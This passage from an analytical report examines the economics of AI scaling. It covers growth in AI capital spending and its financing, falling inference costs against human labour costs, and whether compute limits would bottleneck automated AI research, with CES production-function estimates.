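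If Ho and colleagues are right, developers will get more out of existing text each year, and forecasters can give data a small role. Current evidence favours a middle position, in which better data probably explains a substantial share of past gains but its share at frontier scale is unknown. A large share would not necessarily mean slow progress. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast team that many past improvements in datasets came from work that automated researchers could do by trying different data and measuring the results. They would still need compute for those trials.

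## Investment, revenue and the cost of running models

Spending on power, chips and training tasks can't keep growing at recent rates for many more years, because it would soon take an implausible share of the economy. How long spending keeps growing depends partly on what finished models cost to run, because that cost determines which work AI can do more cheaply than people and how much revenue AI brings in.

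### More dollars and more compute per dollar

Growth in compute has two parts that multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimated AI compute and spending on it in the United States. It used projections of data centres' electricity use to work out how many hours each type of chip could run, then valued those hours at rental prices. Compute rose from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025, or 3.1× a year, while spending rose from $37 billion to $219 billion, or 2.4× a year. A dollar therefore bought about 1.3× as much compute each year as the year before. The paper held the rental price of each type of chip constant, so this figure includes the switch to better chips but not any fall in the price of older ones.

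The table compares their result with Epoch AI's rates for training runs and with a rough calculation for the whole industry.

| | Spending | Compute per dollar | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs (Epoch AI) | 3.5× | 1.49× | 5.2× |
| AI computing in the United States (Korinek and McKelvey) | 2.4× | 1.3× | 3.1× |
| New AI capacity worldwide, against the capital spending of four large buyers | 1.8× | 1.4× | 2.5× |

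The last row is the least exact, because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are not the only buyers of AI chips and they also buy other things. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, AWS.

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in the first two rows and 64% in the last. If annual spending stopped growing, the compute companies bought each year would still grow 1.3–1.5× because of better chips. Installed capacity would also keep rising for some time, because chips last several years and new purchases add to those already in use.

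The laboratories' spending has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI. Two more years at 4× would take Anthropic from an annual rate of $40 billion to $640 billion, almost as much as the four large buyers together are investing in 2026. The growth in the laboratories' spending will therefore probably have to slow before the industry's does.

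### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' plans each quarter. In January they expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the total at about $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. By July the range was $720–745 billion. In October it was $720–740 billion, after Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This points to a shortage of sites rather than of money.

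Growth had not slowed by the third quarter, when the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, the latter for its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Epoch AI puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

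Amazon and Alphabet have told investors that they will spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total, about 37% more than in 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of $1.16 trillion for the largest data-centre companies, or growth of up to 60%. Both growth rates are below 77%. If each dollar buys 1.4× as much compute as the year before, spending growth of 37% would let the amount of compute bought each year grow 1.9×, compared with 2.5× at 77%.

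### Why spending growth has to slow

The table extends the four companies' spending from $725 billion in 2026 at two annual growth rates. The faster rate is 77%, the increase planned for 2026. The slower is 49%, the average annual growth in Wachter and Wachter's (2026) figures for five companies, which rise from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast of $755 billion in 2026. The shares of GDP are based on an American economy of $30 trillion, the round figure in The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*.

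| Year | Growth of 77% | Share of US output | Growth of 49% | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% | $1.1 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 8% | $1.6 trillion | 5% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 13% | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 24% | $3.6 trillion | 12% |

This calculation is not a forecast, since nobody expects four companies to invest $7.1 trillion, a quarter of American output, in 2030. Much of the money would go to sites and suppliers abroad, but it would still equal 6% of world output, which is very roughly $120 trillion. Economic growth between now and 2030 would lower these shares by perhaps a fifth, which doesn't change the conclusion.

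Physical limits also rule out the path. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $7.1 trillion would pay for about 140 GW in one year. The Information also cites McKinsey's projection that all data-centre demand in 2030 will total 156 GW.

AI investment is usually compared with the building of the railways. Willison (2025) quotes an essay by Paul Kedrosky, who estimated in mid-2025 that spending on AI data centres had reached about 20% of the railways' peak share of GDP. If spending kept growing 77% a year while the economy grew 5%, it would pass the railway peak around the middle of 2028. A country can evidently invest that much in one technology for a while, so the railway peak is not an upper limit for AI. But railways lasted for generations, whereas most data-centre spending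 goes on equipment that is obsolete within several years.

Epoch AI's researchers found that training costs grew about 2.5× a year up to 2023. *The tension between AI and productivity*, a World Commerce Review article that republishes work from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, projects that if this growth continued, one model would cost $60 billion to train in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which the article does not consider very plausible.

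It is hard to say what share of output AI investment could reach, but the answer has little effect on when the growth in spending must slow. At 77% a year, spending doubles every fifteen months, so forecasters who put the limit at 8% and 16% of American output would disagree about the date by little more than a year.

### What the investment has to earn

Companies will only keep raising their spending if they expect it to be profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the other 35% into data centres, which it expects to last 7 to 40 years. If one year's investment of $725 billion were split the same way, and the data centres lasted 20 years, the assets would lose about $91 billion of value a year. A 10% return would require another $73 billion, so the investment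 would have to earn around $165 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. On the same assumptions, investment of $7.1 trillion would have to earn $1.6 trillion a year, in addition to the returns needed on earlier years' purchases.

The laboratories' revenue has grown fast enough to make part of this believable, though the figures are weakly sourced. They are usually run rates, meaning recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion at the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, while an August report had put it just over $40 billion. Revenue is unlikely to have grown that much in under seven weeks, so the two reports may define it differently, or one may be wrong.

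If the Anthropic figures are about right, the company was spending about 60% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. Revenue would then have covered its current computing costs, which is much better than losing money on every customer, as AI laboratories are commonly thought to do. However, run rates for revenue and compute leave out other costs, and revenue can fall faster than a company can get out of its compute contracts.

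Together the two run rates come to about $135 billion, less than the $165 billion that one year of the four companies' investment has to earn. The four also sell computing to other customers and use AI in their own products. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that sales at Microsoft's Azure rose 48% in a year and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Some of this cloud revenue comes from the laboratories, so adding it to theirs would count that money twice.

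### How companies could keep raising spending

Until recently, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft paid for data centres out of profits, but that is becoming difficult. Their combined free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital spending) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent about $45 billion more than they took in, and only Microsoft had cash left over.

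Bank of America expects the largest companies' combined free cash flow to be about −$163 billion in 2027. With capital spending of $1.16 trillion, that implies their businesses will generate $1 trillion in cash. If that amount stayed the same in 2028 and spending followed the 77% trend to $2.3 trillion, they would have to find $1.3 trillion elsewhere. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by $400 billion in 2027. So borrowing could support rapid growth for another year or two, but probably not growth of 77% through 2028, unless profits also rise a great deal.

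Companies can also sell shares and other securities. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion this way, and Meta $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The laboratories rely even more on outside funding. Park, writing for the trade outlet Forkast, describes a $15 billion financing package for a data centre that Anthropic will use in Hubbard, Texas. Anthropic could not have paid for the site from its own funds.

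Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. The Information, however, calls capital the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from three specialised cloud companies. The disagreement may come partly from who is borrowing. A laboratory with fast-growing revenue can get a partner to build for it, while a smaller cloud company has to persuade lenders that it will still have customers when its chips are a few years old. Epoch AI's conclusion is about the immediate future, and the sums become much harder to raise after 2027.

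Governments could also pay, particularly if they saw AI as a matter of national security. But the United States already runs an annual deficit of around $1.8 trillion and pays close to $1 trillion in net interest, according to *The AI bubble’s shaky math*, an opinion piece in Arab News. Covering a gap of $1.3 trillion would increase that deficit by more than two thirds. The article also warns that heavy borrowing for data centres raises interest rates for everyone, which would make the data centres more expensive to finance.

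### What could end the growth early

Investors may lose patience before any of these sources runs out. Alphabet did not change its spending plans in October 2026, but its advertising sales from search and other channels grew at the slowest pace in five quarters. Its shares then lost almost $500 billion of value in one day. Amazon's and Meta's shares also fell. A company whose older business pays for its data centres has a problem if AI weakens that business, and the popularity of AI answers has already made Google's search less profitable.

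A sudden stop in spending still looks unlikely in the short run. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Such contracts make it costly to cut spending quickly, but they also make a downturn more dangerous, because a company would have to keep paying for capacity it could not sell. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would also reduce spending. Fitzgerald expects spending of $1 trillion in 2027 only if there is no serious "pacing" of the AI market.

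Spending will most likely keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year from 2027 or 2028. A crash in AI shares could bring this slowdown forward, while revenue growing several-fold a year could postpone it, though only by a year or two.

### The price of a fixed capability

AI companies charge by the token, but users care about what it costs to finish a task:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

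The price per token can fall while the cost of completing a task rises. A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, may cost half as much per token as its predecessor but use ten times as many tokens.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell among the remaining models. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). For competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified,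 which tests the repair of real software, was a factor of 4.7 a year, but it rests on only 13 data points and its confidence interval includes the possibility that the cost rose.

Cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall in the price of running models. The researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can run, because competition should keep their prices close to cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that the cost still fell about 3× a year, which they attributed to better algorithms.

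Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose 3–18× a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how this can happen while the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times more. At constant cost, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software, so the GPQA-Diamond result does not mean that half of all recent progress came from spending more on each answer.

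Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Using 21,024 list prices and a capability score he calculated from many benchmarks, Zhu estimated that the price of a token at constant capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or by a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Sellers hardly changed the prices of existing models, so the fall came from new models that were more capable and cost about the same. Zhu also found no fall between January and July 2026.

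| | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, following each model | the same model's tokens | 1.07× |
| Zhu, at constant capability | tokens across the whole market | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a given benchmark score, among the best-value models | 5–12× |
| Korinek and McKelvey | the cheapest model at each capability level, adjusted for longer answers | 16× |

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13× a year. According to Zhu, that figure tracks the cheapest way to complete a task across different models and settings. This explains most of the gap between the 13× rate and the slower decline in prices across the market. When a new model matches last year's best at a tenth of the price, the lowest price falls tenfold at once, but prices across the market fall much less because many sellers don't change theirs. A buyer who always switches to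 the best offer sees prices fall at close to the 13× rate.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in prices. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in Zhu's data showed signs that developers had trained on the questions. Without those six, the ranking of models barely changed, but prices fell by a factor of only 1.4–1.5 a year.

None of Zhu's estimates shows that completed tasks became cheaper. He has withdrawn the price-per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. In the new version, two estimates show the price per task rising and one shows it falling, but all three intervals are consistent with no change. The main problem is that his source measured tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so the data can't show whether models became more or less concise. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they cannot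 contradict it.

### Whether high running costs last

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divided the agent's cost for a task of that length by the length. If task length and cost both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If cost rises faster than task length, the newest agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

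Ord read the costs from a chart METR published for GPT-5, in which a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the AI agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. Near the limit of their ability, they cost far more. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13, and OpenAI's o3 reached $350. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that part of METR's trend comes from increases in inference spending that companies cannot sustain, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind the trend.

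Ord acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The chart covers few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models seem to have been estimates based on an older model, so the true costs may be several times lower. METR also designed its tests to find the best possible performance, not the cheapest way to reach it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that these costs are real when a capability first appears but do not last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, the cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or 5× a year. Epoch AI's overall estimate was that costs fall very roughly 5–10× a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs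 $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

If the cost fell 5× a year, the same job would still cost $2,000 after two years, or about $18,000 at Zhu's rate for the whole market. Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in cost might slow. Developers train many cheap models to imitate larger ones, and such models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Models below a certain size probably also can't work well as general agents, however well they are trained.

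Ord and Epoch AI also disagreed about reinforcement learning. Ord argued that it helps mainly by teaching models to produce longer outputs, which someone has to pay for on every task. From OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, he estimated that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI accepted that longer outputs explain much of the benefit but gave the 10,000-fold estimate little weight, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Training methods have probably also improved since o1.

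Most of what Ord and Epoch AI say is compatible. Ord describes the cost of each new capability on the day it arrives, and Epoch AI describes what happens to that cost later. The delay before the capability becomes economical is:

delay in years = log(cost at release ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

A capability that costs ten times too much at release becomes affordable after one year if costs fall 10× annually, and after about 1.4 years if they fall 5×. If each new capability starts at the same multiple of the affordable cost, practical use lags the frontier by a constant amount of time. The lag grows only if that multiple keeps rising, as Ord suspects it does. His chart has too little data to settle the question, and cost data for successive frontier models on long tasks would be much better evidence.

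Meta told investors that Muse, its AI agent released in 2026, takes a great deal of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse over ten times more cost-efficient within a year. That improvement would be at the top of Epoch AI's range. Meta has a strong incentive to be optimistic, since it expects Muse to make a profit only after the improvement.

### What AI can do and what it can do more cheaply

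Forecasts based on time horizons estimate when AI will be able to do a task with almost no limit on cost, but forecasts of jobs, revenue or economic growth depend on when AI will do it for less than a person would charge. The example below uses Ord's figures for GPT-5, which completed about half of the tasks in each column. It assumes that someone checks every result, that each check takes an eighth as long as doing the task, and that a person redoes the half that fail.

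| | 45-minute task | 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person at $120 an hour | $90 | $240 |
| GPT-5's attempt | $10 | $240 |
| Checking the result | $11 | $30 |
| A person redoing the failures, on average | $45 | $120 |
| Total with GPT-5 | $66 | $390 |

By the usual measure, GPT-5 could do two-hour tasks. Compared with paying a person, an employer would have saved about a quarter of the cost by using it for 45-minute tasks, but would have spent 60% more by using it for two-hour tasks. For the employer to break even on the two-hour tasks, the cost of each attempt would have had to fall to $90. That would take five to seven months if costs fell 5–10× a year, or almost two years at Zhu's rate of 1.7× a year.

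The result is sensitive to the price data, which Ord doubted. If GPT-5's attempts cost a third as much, the two-hour task would cost $230 and GPT-5 would already have been slightly cheaper than a person. Higher reliability would matter at least as much. By definition, a model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon, so checking the results and redoing the failures would still cost $150 per task even if the model's attempts were free.

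Falling prices also affect the revenue that pays for new data centres. If the price of a task falls tenfold in a year, customers have to buy more than ten times as many tasks for revenue to grow. So far they seem to have done so. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the quality-adjusted output of AI models in the United States grew about 39× a year in 2024 and 2025. They calculated this by dividing spending by their own price index, so any error in the index also affects the estimate.

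A laboratory may be willing to pay more for an AI than for a researcher if the AI finishes in a day what would take the researcher a month. High running costs should therefore delay widespread use of a new capability more than they delay its use in AI research.

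## Computing power for research experiments

A laboratory that can afford AI researchers still needs compute to test their ideas. Economists have tried to measure how much extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but their estimates differ widely.

### What experiments are for

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a language model, such as a new layer design or a new filter for training text, will help. They usually test it by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing them. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes and extrapolate the results to the size they plan to release. They then do a few large trial runs to look for problems that appear only at scale, before the company commits to the final run.

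A laboratory can try more ideas if each test is smaller. With nine times the compute of its final run, it could do nine tests at full size, 900 at a hundredth of the size or 9,000 at a thousandth. However, the results of small tests may not carry over to the large model.

### How much compute research takes

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, which covers final training runs and everything that leads up to them. About $0.5 billion went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and roughly nine times as much went to other R&D.

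Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports of OpenAI's accounts, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then calculated the cost of each final training run separately. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price per chip ($1.50 to $3 an hour).

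The conclusion holds across these wide ranges. With the highest value for all three, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total. If Epoch AI was wrong to double the research figure, final runs took 12.5% of R&D compute spending instead of 10%.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those totals with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

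| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because much of it comes from one video model whose training cost could be between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, the share is about 12%. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax may fit that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

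These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of the operations rather than 10%. Some of the remaining compute is also used to generate training data or train models that the company never releases, rather than to test ideas. Even so, experiments probably use several times as much compute as final runs.

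### Compute for AI researchers

AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so a laboratory with fixed hardware has to divide it between them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. OpenAI acknowledged that such figures do not directly measure research progress.

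OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the median use of agents in the company's research department was 56 times its November 2025 level. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of any laboratory's research spending goes to inference, but these prices allow a rough guess. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers who each used an average of $10,000 of agent time a day, the total would be $10 million a day. The headcount is a round number, and the average is roughly inferred from the median and 90th percentile. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing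 the AI Chip Users explorer*. Agents would then take about 7% of the company's compute, and less if list prices are well above OpenAI's own costs.

At 7% of all compute, agents hardly compete with experiments. But if their share kept growing 62% a month, it would reach half in about four months. Unless that growth slows soon, agents will start to displace experiments and paying customers.

### The most that unlimited researchers could add

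Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Applied to AI research, it is:

pace of progress = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is research labour, human or AI. Both are measured relative to today, so at present K, L and the pace all equal 1. The weight a gives the importance of compute: starting from today, 1% more compute raises the pace by a%. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, and it gives the elasticity of substitution:

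σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

When ρ is zero, σ is 1 and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), known as the Cobb-Douglas function. More labour then always helps, though by less and less. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and leaves a^(1/ρ). With equal weights (a = ½), the highest possible pace is therefore:

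maximum pace = 2^(1/|ρ|)

At ρ = −0.4 this is 2^2.5, or about 6 times today's pace. At ρ = −0.2 it is 2^5, or 32 times.

Epoch AI researchers used a substitution parameter of −0.4 to argue that compute would soon stop any acceleration from software alone. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing in a 2014 study. The Epoch researchers said they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, presents their argument in this form and then disputes it.

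The table shows the pace for different amounts of labour with compute held fixed. All columns use equal weights except the last, which gives compute a weight of two thirds.

| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, a = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 | 58 |
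| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the value of ρ makes little difference. Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an acceleration in its early stages (up to about a thousandfold increase in labour). The table supports this up to about a hundredfold increase, but at a thousandfold, the pace at ρ = 0 is three times the pace at ρ = −0.2.

The debate is mostly about ρ, but the weight of compute, *a*, also matters a great deal. If markets are competitive, a company spends on each input in proportion to what it adds, so compute's share of research spending is an estimate of *a*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share between 59% and 75%, with a central value of two thirds. At ρ = −0.2, raising *a* from one half to two thirds lowers the maximum pace from 32 to about 8.

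In a survey, OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 101. If losing 30% of compute hurts a team as much as losing 40% of its staff, then 0.7^a = 0.6^(1 − a), and a is about 0.59. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but the resulting weight agrees with the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range. With that weight, the maximum pace at ρ = −0.2 is about 14.

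### Davidson's case for a looser limit

Published estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum pace between 2 and 100 times the current pace if the two inputs have equal weights. Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research and mostly exaggerate the bottleneck.

Davidson's objection to extrapolation is hard to dispute. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas forecasts of automated research involve factors of a thousand or more. Within the observed range, the function gives nearly the same results for every plausible ρ. For example, doubling labour raises the pace 1.41× at ρ = 0 and 1.38× at ρ = −0.4. This undermines confident claims of a low maximum, but it also undermines Davidson's own range, since he extrapolates the same function equally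 far.

Davidson also argues that substitution gets easier over time. A factory that suddenly gains workers has too few machines for them at first, but in the long run it can adopt methods that suit its new mix of inputs. He thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Unlike a factory, however, a laboratory on fixed hardware can't replace its machines and can change only its methods. It would also need experiments to find out which new methods work, and some of those take weeks however fast the researchers think. Ho and Whitfill make the related point that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for results.

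The estimates for other industries cover the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Their median answer was sixfold. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but sixfold exceeds the 5.7-fold maximum from unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4. If the guesses are even roughly right, ρ = −0.4 can't describe gains in skill. A better researcher chooses better experiments and learns more from each, which partly makes up for having few of them.

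So far, agents seem to add more quantity than judgement. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and thought they were better than the agents at choosing what to test. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher each day. If a team would give up 40% of its staff to keep its agents, the agents are worth about two thirds of an extra researcher for each one employed, and an agent's workday is worth roughly an eighth of a person's. The argument about skill therefore concerns future systems, though one of the researchers doubted that people would keep their advantage for long.

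Davidson also argues that what matters for research is the number of experiments, which can grow even if hardware does not. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training run. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because the laboratory uses the same algorithms to make its largest run more capable.

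Davidson answers that such experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade and that this has not slowed algorithmic progress. Recent growth rates support the first claim. The largest runs have grown about 5× a year and world AI capacity about 3.3×, so the number of frontier-sized runs the world could do has fallen by about a third a year. The second claim is less certain, partly because laboratories also hired many more researchers, who may have made up for the scarcity. The argument also depends on findings from small runs holding in large ones, which Josephson disputes for the biggest advances in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025).

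Finally, there may be several ways to improve AI, and progress needs only one that uses little compute. For example, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small model that proposes tokens for the large one to check. These experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. GPT-5.6 Sol also rewrote the code that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%.

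Such savings free up chips for research without requiring any frontier-sized experiment. But each makes an existing model only modestly more efficient to run, and a laboratory can remove a given inefficiency only once. The other routes that Davidson lists, such as collecting training data from a model's own use or building better software around a model, also need compute to test whether they work. Having several routes probably delays the compute limit but does not remove it.

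### Where his range comes from

Davidson bases his preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, mainly on the maximum pace he considers plausible. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, he finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. At equal weights, a maximum of 30 corresponds to ρ of about −0.2. The range therefore reflects his judgement about the maximum pace and is not further evidence for it. The conversion also depends on the weights, and if compute has a weight of two thirds, a maximum above 30 requires ρ above −0.12. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum.

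He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines such an explosion as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency normally grows 3× a year, a 100,000-fold increase would ordinarily take about 10.5 years.

At equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that would take about a thousand times today's research labour throughout the year. With a weight of two thirds on computing power it would be impossible, because the maximum speed-up is 7.6-fold. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that ideas become harder to find, which would make the target harder to reach. On these assumptions, the lower half of Davidson's estimate is easier to defend. A faster baseline would help his case. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 10× a year for software progress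 of all kinds, and at that rate the pace would need to rise only fivefold.

### What laboratories' spending implies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for AI research directly from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets. The data consisted of 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year.

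Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that wants the most research for its money should use more compute per researcher. The size of the response gives the elasticity:

log(research compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 1, then doubling wages relative to the price of compute doubles compute per researcher, and each input keeps its share of the budget. If compute per researcher more than doubles, the inputs are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which implies about a sixfold rise. By this estimate, researchers and compute are close substitutes, and a shortage of compute would do little to slow automated research.

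The other version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of the largest training run. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

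The two results differ so much because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. If the price of an operation halves while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute costs five times as much. In the first version, a company that moves its budget towards compute appears to be taking advantage of a lower price, while in the second it appears to be paying more for something it can't do without.

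Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. The brackets give standard errors that allow for uncertainty in the data.

| Sample or method | σ, with compute | σ, with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
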